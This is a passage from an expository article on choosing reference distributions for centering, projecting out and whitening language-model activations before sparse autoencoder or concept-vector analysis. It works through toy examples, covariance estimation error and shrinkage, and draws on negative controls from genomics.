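# Choosing Reference Distributions to Remove Nuisance Variation from Model Activations

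## Activations, sparse autoencoders and nuisance variation

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for every piece of that input. Interpretability researchers study these lists to find out what information the network holds and how it uses that information. They often adjust the numbers first by subtracting the mean, removing a few directions or rescaling the whole space. Each adjustment relies on statistics from a collection of inputs that the researcher chooses. This choice can change what the analysis finds, but it tends to get little attention. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) notes that earlier work applied even the simplest adjustment, subtracting the mean, inconsistently and gave no clear account of when it matters.

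### Activations as sums of directions

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one unit of input. In a language model, the unit is a token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. In an image model, it is usually a small patch of the image. The glossary of *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) gives the typical example of the residual stream after the eighth layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The residual stream is the running vector to which each layer adds its results. Even in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, each of these vectors has 512 entries.

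Reading the entries one by one does not get far. A single neuron tends to respond in several unrelated contexts, and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, see little reason to expect concepts in the residual stream to line up with individual entries at all. So researchers mostly read an activation as a sum of directions, one for each concept that the input involves. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives the idea a compact form. If the network has a vector $c_i$ for each of $n$ concepts in the input, then the activation is

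$$h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n.$$

The linear representation hypothesis draws heavily on earlier work on word vectors. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if gender were a vector that could be added or subtracted. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) credit a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues with popularizing the hypothesis under its present name.

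Take a token near the end of a long, sad letter. On this reading its activation is roughly

$$x = \mu + \ell\, u_{\text{length}} + s\, u_{\text{sad}} + \text{other concepts},$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation, $\ell$ measures how far into the text the token sits and $s$ measures how sad the passage is. (A long text has more late tokens than a short one, so text length reaches the activations by way of position.) If the equation holds, a researcher can measure sadness by projecting the activation onto $u_{\text{sad}}$. She can also subtract the length term and keep the sadness, and the whole practice of removing unwanted variation rests on that step.

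Activations can often be treated as a sum of directions, but this depends on the concept. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a model that Neel Nanda and colleagues studied, trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are classifiers that only take a weighted sum of the entries, could tell black stones from white ones with just 62–75% accuracy. Probes that separated "my" stones from "your" stones reached 99%. The model had a direction for whose stones they were, but not for their colour, which is the concept a human would try first. Other concepts do not lie on a line. Some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. Text length is also an awkward case. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, represents the number of characters in a line of text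 on low-dimensional curved surfaces. Removing one straight direction from a curved representation will probably leave some of it behind. The sum of directions is therefore a working assumption, and Lee and colleagues argue that it becomes a definite claim only for a particular model, layer, concept and dataset.

### Sparse autoencoders

Even if an activation is a sum of directions, the directions are not known in advance, and there may be more of them than the activation has entries. Cunningham and colleagues describe the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if few are present at a time, because overlapping directions then seldom interfere. Each activation would be a sparse sum, with only a few terms from a very long list of directions, and the task is to recover that list from many activations.

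A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train for this purpose. In the notation of Simon and colleagues, lightly adapted, it takes an activation $x$ through an encoder, a sparsity rule and a decoder:

$$z_{\text{pre}} = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}$$

$$z = \sigma(z_{\text{pre}})$$

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j f_j$$

The encoder subtracts a learned bias $b$ from $x$ and computes $n$ scores, where $n$ is larger than the number of entries in $x$, often several times larger. The sparsity rule $\sigma$ turns these scores into strengths $z_j$, most of which are zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by a learned direction $f_j$, sums the results and adds $b$ back. A feature is one of these directions together with its strength on each input, and the dictionary is the full set of directions. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the reconstruction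 loss, which is the squared distance $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ between an activation and its reconstruction, averaged over many activations.

Two types of SAE are common, and they differ in how they enforce sparsity. Cunningham and colleagues used a ReLU function, which replaces negative scores with zero, and added an L1 penalty on the sum of the strengths:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j.$$

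A larger $\lambda$ gives sparser codes, but it also shrinks the coefficients of the concepts that remain. Suppose that one concept is present with strength $a$, and that the dictionary contains exactly its direction, at unit length. The coefficient that minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is $z = a - \lambda/2$, or zero when $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, so faint concepts are lost.

TopK SAEs avoid the penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keep only the $k$ largest scores for each input, set the others to zero and train on the reconstruction loss alone. This sets the number of active features directly and removes the shrinkage. In their tests, TopK SAEs also reconstructed activations better than ReLU SAEs at the same sparsity. The team trained a TopK SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations.

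The features can be surprisingly specific. Cunningham and colleagues found several that respond to apostrophes, each in different contexts. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are best at finding concepts the researcher could not have named beforehand, since simpler methods often detect known concepts better. This is a reasonable reading of mixed evidence, and it makes preprocessing more important. A researcher training a probe for sadness supplies labels for sadness, but one training an SAE supplies only activations and a loss, so these must determine which features it learns.

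### What squared error rewards

Neither loss refers to meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that the usual objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity rather than the recovery of any particular structure.

Reconstruction, in turn, is mostly about variance. Let $v_1, v_2, \dots$ be the principal components of the activations: perpendicular directions of unit length, in order of how much the activations vary along them. By Pythagoras's theorem the squared error splits into one term per direction:

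$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 = \sum_i \big(v_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})\big)^2.$$

If an SAE always outputs the mean activation along $v_i$, its expected squared error along $v_i$ equals the variance of the activations in that direction. Doing the same for a direction with a hundred times the variance therefore produces a hundred times the error.

If length and sadness in the letter example lie along perpendicular directions, with variances of 100 and 1, then an SAE that reproduces length perfectly and misses sadness entirely leaves about 1% of the total variance unexplained, while one that does the reverse leaves about 99%. Explaining one more percentage point of the variance in length lowers the reconstruction loss as much as explaining all of the variance in sadness. The sparsity rules also favor high-variance concepts, because a concept that only ever moves the activation a little may fall below the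 L1 threshold or fail to reach the top $k$.

This tendency can be proved for an autoencoder with a linear encoder and decoder. Peng and colleagues recall the classical result that principal component analysis minimises the loss, so a linear autoencoder with room for only a few dimensions keeps the directions of highest variance and drops the others. The theorem does not apply to an SAE, which is nonlinear and has room for many more features, but an SAE's loss weights errors in the same way. Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues (2025), in *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning*, encountered the problem in a model of microscope images. The dominant directions there typically reflect biology present in every experiment, such as the cell cycle, while the team wanted to see the effects of switching off particular genes.

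Language models can show the imbalance in an extreme form. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured ten of them and found that 70–99.9% of the variance in middle layers lay along the first principal component. The cause is massive activations, unusually large values in a few entries at a few tokens. If $w_1$ is the first component's share of the variance, the fraction of variance that an SAE leaves unexplained (FVU) splits as

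$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{first}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

When $w_1$ is close to 1, the last term contributes very little. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

The algebra of the SAE loss favors high-variance directions, but the effect on the dictionary varies and has to be measured. The evidence does not show that SAEs devote most of their dictionaries to these directions. In Delisle and Tan's models, the features that jointly reconstructed the first principal component made up only about 1% of the features in use, although they were concentrated at the top of a ranking by importance to the model's predictions. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, examined the features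 that are active on more than a tenth of tokens in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. One pair of opposed features reconstructed most of the first component, and the other dense features did not lie mainly in the top five components.

### Nuisance variation

Nuisance variation is variation in activations that is irrelevant to the question a researcher is asking, though it may be relevant to another. High variance is not in itself a defect. For example, length might dominate the activations because the model needs information about position in the text, and whether to remove that variation depends on what the researcher is trying to learn.

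Suppose the question is how a model represents emotion. The researcher collects sad stories and calm stories, averages the activations of each group and subtracts one average from the other. If the sad stories happen to run longer, the result is

$$m_{\text{sad}} - m_{\text{calm}} = (\bar{s}_{\text{sad}} - \bar{s}_{\text{calm}})\,u_{\text{sad}} + (\bar{\ell}_{\text{sad}} - \bar{\ell}_{\text{calm}})\,u_{\text{length}},$$

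where the bars denote averages over each group, and all else is assumed equal. Part of this "sadness vector" is a length vector. It will give high readings late in any long document, including a cheerful one. For this question text length is a nuisance.

Sun and colleagues studied how Gemma 2 2B tracks position. They took text in stretches of 1,024 tokens, looked for features whose direction correlated with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the input, and found all three kinds. They suggest that a model may keep this information available at every token because predicting a full stop depends on how far into the sentence the token is. For this question, length is the signal and emotion would be the nuisance. If someone had removed length from the activations for the emotion study, researchers using those same activations to study position would have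 had much less to find.

The problem with emotion vectors has appeared in practice, though length is only one possible cause. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 171 emotion words from stories that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote, and found that factors unrelated to emotion sometimes affected the readings. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports a similar problem on ordinary text, where the highest readings fell on contractions such as "didn't" and on citation or figure tokens. Part of this pattern also appeared in extreme readings along other directions in the same texts, so it was not entirely specific to emotion vectors.

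Lamsiyah and colleagues describe the same reversal for language identity. One team removes it from text embeddings so that a search engine can match documents across languages, while another strengthens it to control which language a model writes in. The teams have different goals, so no statistic of the activations could show which of them is right.

### The reference distribution

To remove length and keep emotion, the researcher needs a way to tell them apart. She can get one from a second set of activations, called the reference distribution. She uses its mean, covariance or main directions to transform the activations under study, called the target data.

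Three operations use the reference distribution. Centering subtracts its mean from every activation. Projecting out removes an activation's component along chosen directions, such as those in which the reference distribution varies most, and leaves the rest unchanged. Whitening centers the activations and then applies a linear map that gives the reference distribution unit variance in every direction and no correlations between coordinates.

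The reference texts determine what the projection removes, although the arithmetic is always the same. If the researcher projects out the main direction of variation in a set of emotionally neutral texts of many different lengths, she removes length, because these texts vary in length and hardly at all in emotion. If the neutral texts are all equally long, length contributes little to the main direction and may well survive. If she uses the emotional stories themselves, emotion is one of the things that vary, so she may remove what she wants to study.

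Published work uses different reference distributions. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, whiten with a general sample of the activations at the layer they study. Donhauser and colleagues whiten with images of untreated cells only. Sofroniew and colleagues project out the main directions of activations on emotionally neutral transcripts. This raises the questions of how a researcher should choose the reference distribution and how that choice changes the features she finds.

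Genomics has faced the first of these questions for about two decades. A gene-expression experiment measures thousands of genes at once, so each sample is a long vector, much like an activation. The measurements carry batch effects, which are differences between groups of samples caused by how or when a laboratory processed them, and these can be larger than the biological differences. Across a large collection of public studies, *Extraction and analysis of signatures from the Gene Expression Omnibus* estimates that batch effects account for about 18.7% of the variance on average, and the difference between treated and control samples for about 16.7%. *Propensity scores as a novel method to guide sample allocation* cites an examination of nine public datasets in which up to 99.5% of the measured quantities correlated with a technical variable.

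The consequences are similar to those of the overlong sad stories. *Adjusting for Batch Effects in DNA Methylation Microarray Data, a Lesson Learned* describes a study that compared gene expression between two ethnic groups and found more than 4,000 genes that seemed to differ. Akey and colleagues reanalysed the data and noticed that the laboratory had produced most of the European measurements two years before the Asian ones, and this gap in dates probably caused the differences.

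Geneticists responded with better experimental designs and with negative controls, which are measurements that the factor of interest should not affect. They also learned that a correction can remove the effect they want to study. Jacob, Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed (2015), in *Correcting gene expression data*, warn that this can happen when the unwanted variation is correlated with the factor of interest.

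## What centering, projecting out and whitening do

How much signal a correction destroys depends on both the operation and the reference distribution. Centering only moves the origin, projecting out permanently deletes directions, and whitening rescales activations along each direction without deleting any.

The formulas need two statistics. For $n$ reference activations $r_1, \dots, r_n$ with $d$ entries each, the mean and covariance are

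$$\mu_R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k r_k, \qquad \Sigma_R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k (r_k - \mu_R)(r_k - \mu_R)^\top.$$

The variance of the reference along any unit direction $v$ is $v^\top \Sigma_R\, v$. The eigenvectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of $\Sigma_R$ are the principal components of the reference, and the eigenvalue $\rho_i$ is the reference's variance along $v_i$.

### Centering

$$x_{\text{centered}} = x - \mu_R$$

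Centering subtracts the same vector, $\mu_R$, from every activation, so the distances between activations and the covariance of the target data stay the same. Adding $\mu_R$ back restores the original activations exactly. Centering changes only the position of zero, which affects quantities measured from zero, such as the length of an activation or the angle between two activations.

After centering, the average target activation is $\mu_T - \mu_R$, where $\mu_T$ is the target mean. If the researcher uses her sad letters as their own reference, this difference is zero, and centering removes whatever all the letters share. If she subtracts the mean of neutral letters instead, the shared sadness remains as a constant offset. Donhauser and colleagues subtract the mean of untreated cells, so zero represents the untreated state.

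### Projecting out

To project out a unit direction $u$, subtract the component of the activation along it:

$$x_{\text{proj}} = x - (u \cdot x)\,u.$$

For several perpendicular unit directions, written as the columns of a matrix $U$, the formula becomes $x - UU^\top x$. Activations that differ only along the removed directions become identical, so this step is irreversible without stored copies of the removed components.

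The cost to the signal depends on one angle. Let the signal be a vector $s$ at angle $\theta$ to $u$. Its component along $u$ has squared length $\|s\|^2\cos^2\theta$, and by Pythagoras's theorem the remainder is

$$\|s_{\text{proj}}\|^2 = \|s\|^2 \sin^2\theta.$$

Projecting out $u$ leaves a signal perpendicular to $u$ unchanged. A signal at 60° to $u$ keeps 75% of its squared length, and one at 30° keeps only 25%. Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so projecting out $k$ random directions in $d$ dimensions removes, on average, a fraction $k/d$ of a signal's squared length. For ten directions in 2,304 dimensions, that is 0.4%. But the directions that researchers project out are not random. If the neutral letters vary somewhat in mood, their main direction of variation may partly align with sadness, and projecting it out can then remove much of the sadness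 signal.

The $\sin^2\theta$ loss comes from removing length at right angles, and a slanted projection can avoid it. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing labelled concepts from activations, derives the linear edit that hides a concept from every linear classifier while moving the activations as little as possible on average. Suppose the researcher has a label that marks each letter as long or short. Let $u$ now be the covariance of the activations with that label, and let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of the activations she edits. For one such label the general formula reduces to

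$$x_{\text{erased}} = x - \frac{u^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{u^\top \Sigma^{-1} u}\; u.$$

The edit still moves activations along $u$, but it uses $\Sigma^{-1}$ to calculate how far. If length and sadness vary independently and account for all the variation in a plane, then $u^\top\Sigma^{-1}s = 0$, and the formula subtracts the length term without changing the sadness term, even when $u$ and $s$ are 30° apart.

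This benefit depends on the data used to estimate $\Sigma$. If she uses neutral letters that vary in length and otherwise vary equally in all directions, $u$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$. The edit is then the same as the ordinary projection and has the same $\sin^2\theta$ loss. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two edits agree when the data have zero mean and identity covariance.

Using labels also makes it possible to guarantee that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at the label. *LEACE* proves that this holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation. Projecting out the top principal component of some neutral texts does not guarantee this, because long and short texts may still differ on average along other directions.

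### Whitening

Whitening centers the activations on the reference mean and multiplies by a matrix $W$:

$$y = W(x - \mu_R), \qquad W \Sigma_R W^\top = I.$$

Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, write the condition as $W^\top W = \Sigma_R^{-1}$ and point out that infinitely many matrices satisfy it, since a rotation of white data is still white. Let $V$ hold the principal components as columns and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of the variances $\rho_i$. Then PCA whitening uses

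$$W = D^{-1/2}V^\top,$$

which rotates the activations onto the principal components and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. ZCA whitening uses $W = V D^{-1/2} V^\top$, which also rotates the result back. Kessy and colleagues prove that this version keeps the whitened vectors as close as possible to the originals in squared distance.

The choice matters if someone wants to read individual entries. It matters much less for an SAE, because every valid $W$ gives the same distances between activations:

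$$\|W(x - x')\|^2 = (x - x')^\top \Sigma_R^{-1} (x - x').$$

Some dependence on the rotation may remain in training, since common optimisers such as Adam scale the step for each parameter separately.

If every $\rho_i$ is positive, whitening deletes no information, because $x = \mu_R + W^{-1}y$ recovers the original activation. The whitened activations still encode text length, though with only unit variance in the reference distribution, and an unregularised linear probe could predict it as well as before.

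Per-dimension scaling divides each entry of the activation by that entry's own standard deviation. Unlike whitening, it leaves the correlations between entries in place. If two entries have a correlation of 0.9, scaling gives each of them unit variance, but the variance is 1.9 along the diagonal where they are equal and 0.1 perpendicular to it. Whitening brings both to 1. A dominant direction that runs across many entries can therefore survive per-dimension scaling.

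### An example with two axes

Suppose axis 1 is length and axis 2 is sadness. The reference is a set of neutral letters with covariance $\text{diag}(100, 1)$, meaning length has variance 100, sadness has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The target letters have covariance $\text{diag}(100, 5)$. Length varies equally in both sets, and the signal adds 4 to the variance on axis 2.

| Operation | Variance of target, axis 1 | Variance of target, axis 2 | Share on axis 2 |
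|---|---|---|---|
| None, or centering | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Whitening on the target | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Whitening on the reference | 1 | 5 | 83% |
| Whitening on a reference with half the signal variance | 1 | 1.67 | 63% |
| Whitening on a reference with all of it | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Projecting out axis 1 | 0 | 5 | 100% |

In the raw data, length holds 95% of the variance. Whitening on the target makes the two axes equal, so sadness no longer disappears behind length, but nothing marks it as the interesting one. Whitening on the neutral letters does mark it. In general, if the target covariance is the reference covariance plus a signal part $\Sigma_S$, the whitened target has covariance

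$$W(\Sigma_R + \Sigma_S)W^\top = I + W\Sigma_S W^\top.$$

Everything that varies equally in both sets ends up with a variance of 1, and the signal ends up with a larger variance. This advantage comes entirely from the signal being absent from the reference. If the neutral letters vary in sadness as much as the target letters do, the result is $(1, 1)$ again.

Projecting out axis 1 gives the highest share, but only because length and sadness are perpendicular here and the researcher knows which axis to delete. If she later wants to study length, she has to go back to the original activations.

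### Contrastive PCA

Contrastive PCA also compares a target with a reference, but it subtracts covariances where whitening divides by them. Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, look for the unit direction $v$ that maximises

$$v^\top(\Sigma_T - \alpha\,\Sigma_R)\,v,$$

where $\Sigma_T$ is the target covariance and $\alpha$ sets the penalty on variance in the reference. The solutions are the top eigenvectors of $\Sigma_T - \alpha\Sigma_R$. The method keeps only the first few of these, typically two, so it is a tool for finding and plotting directions. It discards the rest of the activation, whereas whitening keeps all of it.

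With $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary PCA on the target. In the two-axis example the matrix is $\text{diag}(100 - 100\alpha,\; 5 - \alpha)$, so the top component is length until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.96 and sadness after that. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the method approaches projecting out every direction in which the reference varies and then running PCA on what remains.

Abid and colleagues tested the method on handwritten zeros and ones superimposed on photographs of grass. Ordinary PCA captured the variation in the grass and did not separate the digits. With photographs of grass alone as the reference and $\alpha = 2$, the data formed two clusters, one for each digit. Photographs of bicycles or of the sky worked about as well, because their pixels covary in similar ways. So the reference does not have to match the nuisance exactly, at least when the nuisance is this generic.

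The choice of $\alpha$ is a nuisance of its own. Abid and colleagues try 40 values between 0.1 and 1,000 and show the user a few results that differ. Salloum and Kuo (2019), in *Efficient Image Splicing Localization via Contrastive Feature Extraction*, propose a variant called cPCA++ that needs no such search. It ranks directions by a ratio,

$$\frac{v^\top \Sigma_T\, v}{v^\top \Sigma_R\, v},$$

and its top directions are the ones that whitening on the reference followed by PCA would find. In the example the ratios are 1 and 5.

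Whitening on the reference depends on the ratio of target variance to reference variance, so it can inflate an axis where both are negligible. For example, a third axis might have variance 0.001 in the reference and 0.01 in the target. Contrastive PCA with $\alpha = 1$ uses the difference, so it scores this axis at 0.009, far below the 4 for sadness. But the ratio is 10, so after whitening this axis has twice the variance of the sadness axis, and a researcher could easily mistake it for a discovery.

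*An online algorithm for contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (Golkar, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2022) replaces $\Sigma_R$ in the ratio with $(1-\beta)I + \beta\,\Sigma_R$, where $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary PCA, and $\beta = 1$ gives the full ratio. On digits superimposed on natural photographs, this method separated zeros from ones over a much wider range of settings than contrastive PCA did.

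Sometimes no reference without the signal exists. PCA++, which is a different method from cPCA++ despite the name, works with pairs. Wu, Sun and Yang (2025), in *PCA++*, assume that both members of a pair share the signal but have independent nuisance variation and noise. For the letters, this could mean telling the same sad story at two unrelated lengths. The covariance between the two members of a pair, $\Sigma_{\text{pair}}$, then contains only the signal, because independent variation averages out. PCA++ ranks directions by

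$$\frac{v^\top \Sigma_{\text{pair}}\, v}{v^\top \Sigma_T\, v}.$$

If the shared sadness accounts for 4 of the 5 units of variance on axis 2, the scores are 0 for length and 0.8 for sadness. In a simulation with 5,000 pairs, 2,000 dimensions and a strong nuisance, Wu and colleagues report an error of 0.999 for ordinary PCA and 0.212 for PCA++, where 0 means perfect recovery of the signal directions and 1 means no recovery. They generated the data from the model that PCA++ assumes, so the method may perform worse on real activations.

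### Two uses of whitening in SAE training

A researcher who trains an SAE on whitened activations has to decide where to compute the loss, and this choice changes what the SAE optimises.

Donhauser and colleagues compute the loss in whitened space, comparing the whitened activation $y$ with its reconstruction $\hat{y}$. Let $\hat{x} = \mu_R + W^{-1}\hat{y}$ be the same reconstruction in the original coordinates. Then $y - \hat{y} = W(x - \hat{x})$, and since $W^\top W = \Sigma_R^{-1}$,

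$$\|y - \hat{y}\|^2 = (x - \hat{x})^\top \Sigma_R^{-1}(x - \hat{x}) = \sum_i \frac{\big(v_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})\big)^2}{\rho_i}.$$

The loss divides the squared error along each principal component by the reference's variance there. In the two-axis example, missing length entirely used to cost 100 and missing sadness 5. With whitening on the neutral letters the costs are 1 and 5. (Donhauser's team also scales each whitened activation to unit length, which divides its error by $\|y\|^2$ as well.)

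Sarawatula and Klindt map the output back first and compute $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ in the original space. Their encoder and decoder work on whitened activations, but the whole pipeline is an ordinary SAE with different parameters. Substituting $y = W(x - \mu_R)$ into the SAE equations gives

$$W_{\text{enc}}' = W_{\text{enc}}W, \qquad f_j' = W^{-1}f_j, \qquad b' = \mu_R + W^{-1}b.$$

Because $W$ is invertible, any SAE on raw activations corresponds to one on whitened activations with the same output and reconstruction loss. If nothing constrains the lengths of the decoder directions, the best achievable loss is also the same. Sarawatula and Klindt's statement that their method gives equal importance to all directions is true of the encoder's input but not of the loss, where an error along a high-variance direction counts as much as it did before whitening.

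Whitening can still change which SAE the training finds. It changes the starting point, because a random encoder that sees whitened inputs responds to length and sadness on similar terms, while one that sees raw inputs responds mostly to length. It also changes the gradient steps. Under plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the chain rule gives

$$\Delta f_j' = -\eta\,\Sigma_R\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_j'}, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{enc}}' = -\eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{\text{enc}}'}\,\Sigma_R^{-1}.$$

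For the same gradient, the decoder moves 100 times as far along length as along sadness, and for the encoder this ratio is reversed. Adam would alter these ratios. Sarawatula and Klindt argue that the net effect is an easier optimisation problem, and support this with a two-dimensional simulation. They leave measuring gradients on real activations to future work.

An L1 penalty adds another effect. Training has to fix the length of the decoder directions, since otherwise the SAE could halve every strength, double every direction and pay half the penalty for the same output. Sarawatula and Klindt apply the penalty in whitened space. If $f_j$ has unit length there and points along a principal component with variance $\rho$, then $f_j'$ has length $\sqrt{\rho}$ in the original space. For a concept present with strength $a$, the SAE minimises

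$$(a - \sqrt{\rho}\,z)^2 + \lambda z,$$

which gives a reconstructed strength of $\sqrt{\rho}\,z = a - \lambda/(2\sqrt{\rho})$, or zero if that is negative. Without whitening, the loss was $\lambda/2$ for every concept. Now length loses only $\lambda/20$, while sadness still loses $\lambda/2$. The penalty has become more lenient towards the high-variance direction, which is the opposite of what one might expect from whitening. With the loss in whitened space the formula is $a - \lambda\sqrt{\rho}/2$, so length loses $5\lambda$.

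Fixed decoder lengths also matter for TopK SAEs, because the $k$ places go to the largest strengths, which are now in whitened units. This tends to help sadness get a place. The combined effect on a real dictionary is hard to predict from the algebra. Sarawatula and Klindt found that whitening improved more of their scores for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs.

### Errors in the estimated covariance

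So far we have assumed that $\Sigma_R$ is known exactly, but in practice a researcher estimates it from a finite sample. The mean is easy to estimate. With 32,768 independent activations and unit variance in each of 2,304 dimensions, the expected squared error of the estimated mean vector is $2304/32768 \approx 0.07$, while a typical centered activation has a squared length of about 2,304.

The covariance is much harder. Suppose that the true variance is 1 in every direction. A sample will still show some directions with more variance and some with less, purely by chance. The Marchenko–Pastur law, which *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) sets out, says that when $d$ and $n$ are large the estimated eigenvalues spread over the interval from

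$$\left(1 - \sqrt{d/n}\right)^2 \quad\text{to}\quad \left(1 + \sqrt{d/n}\right)^2.$$

Sarawatula and Klindt fitted their whitening map for Gemma 2 2B on a matrix of this size, 32,768 activations with 2,304 entries. If the activations were independent, the interval would run from about 0.54 to 1.60. Whitening divides by these estimates, so new activations would have a variance of about 1.85 along the direction with the lowest estimate and 0.62 along the one with the highest, a threefold difference in data that is supposed to be white. A signal that multiplies the variance by 5 would still stand out, but one that multiplies it by 1.5 might not. The problem doesn't show up in the sample used for the fit, because whitening gives that sample a variance of exactly 1 in every direction.

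Activations from the same text are not independent, which makes the variance estimates even less accurate. Sarawatula and Klindt used stretches of 1,024 tokens, so 32,768 activations could come from as few as 32 stretches. No simple formula converts correlated tokens into an equivalent number of independent ones, but if the sample were equivalent to a quarter as many independent activations, the interval would widen to roughly 0.22 to 2.34. With fewer independent samples than dimensions, some estimated variances would be zero and whitening would be impossible without a correction.

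Projecting out a few dominant directions is less fragile, since it needs only the top of the spectrum. Wu and colleagues recall that, in noise of unit variance, PCA can detect a direction only if its extra variance exceeds $\sqrt{d/n}$, which is about 0.27 here. A nuisance with a hundred times the variance of everything else is far above this threshold.

### The stabilising constant and shrinkage

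The usual fix for whitening is to add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to every variance before dividing. *Isotropy Matters* (2024), a paper on embeddings for code search, writes the ZCA version as

$$W = V(D + \varepsilon I)^{-1/2}V^\top$$

and uses $\varepsilon$ to control how strongly the map whitens. A direction with $\rho_i$ far above $\varepsilon$ gets nearly full whitening, while one far below it keeps a small variance. In the three-axis example, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives the target variances of about 1.00, 4.55 and 0.10, so the negligible third axis no longer outranks sadness. Larger constants gradually undo the whitening. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the sadness axis holds 71% of the variance, and at $\varepsilon = 100$ it holds 9%. To map activations back, the researcher has to multiply by $\sqrt{\rho_i + \varepsilon}$ rather than $\sqrt{\rho_i}$, or the round trip will shrink the weakest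 directions.

Linear shrinkage is nearly the same fix, from statistics. It replaces the estimated covariance $\hat{\Sigma}_R$ with a weighted average,

$$(1 - \gamma)\,\hat{\Sigma}_R + \gamma\, m I,$$

where $m$ is a typical variance and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Apart from an overall scale, this equals adding $\varepsilon = \gamma m/(1 - \gamma)$, and with $m = 1$ it is the softened ratio of Golkar and colleagues. Its advantage is that theory can supply the weight. *Cleaning large correlation matrices* (2016) describes an estimator from 2004 that computes the amount of shrinkage from the data.

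For correlation matrices the average variance is 1, so $m = 1$ is a natural choice. The choice is harder for activations, because if $m$ is the average variance and one direction dominates, that direction largely determines $m$. In the two-axis example the average is 50.5, and a modest weight of $\gamma = 0.1$ turns the reference variances into about 95 and 6. The share of sadness falls from 83% to 44%, below what whitening on the target gives. Delisle and Tan found language models in which a single component held more than 99% of the variance, where the effect would be far stronger. It is probably safer to handle such a component separately before choosing $m$ or $\varepsilon$.

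Another way to stabilise the inverse is to keep only the top principal components of $\Sigma_R$ and drop the rest. PCA++ does this successfully with the covariance of the target, which contains the signal. With a reference chosen because it lacks the signal, the same step can remove the signal from the target. Wu and colleagues point out that a truncated cPCA++ would do this by projecting the target onto directions that contain no signal. In the two-axis example, keeping only the top direction of the neutral letters would preserve length and remove sadness.

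## What makes a control valid: negative controls in genomics

In the two-axis example, whitening on neutral letters singled out sadness because we assumed that the reference lacked the extra variation in sadness. With real data, a researcher has to defend that assumption. Geneticists face the same problem when they use negative controls, and they have worked out fairly precisely what conditions a control has to meet.

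### A model of wanted and unwanted variation

Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed (2012), in *Using control genes to correct for unwanted variation in microarray data*, introduced a method called "remove unwanted variation" (RUV), which has since grown into a family. The family shares a linear model of an experiment that measures $n$ genes in $m$ samples:

$$Y = X\beta + W\alpha + \varepsilon.$$

- $Y$ ($m \times n$) holds the measurements, usually on a log scale, with one row per sample and one column per gene.
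- $X$ ($m \times p$) holds the factors of interest. In a study of sex differences, it could be one column with 1 for each man and 0 for each woman.
- $\beta$ ($p \times n$) holds the effect of each factor of interest on each gene.
- $W$ ($m \times k$) holds the unwanted factors, such as the laboratory or the quality of the RNA.
- $\alpha$ ($k \times n$) holds the effect of each unwanted factor on each gene.
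- $\varepsilon$ ($m \times n$) is noise.

(These letters are standard in genetics. $W$ is not the whitening matrix here, and $\alpha$ is not the weight in contrastive PCA.)

The researcher observes $Y$ and usually $X$, but these do not determine the rest. For any $p \times k$ matrix $A$, replacing $W$ with $W + XA$ and $\beta$ with $\beta - A\alpha$ leaves the model's fit unchanged. So a difference between men and women could come from sex, from the laboratory or from any mixture of the two.

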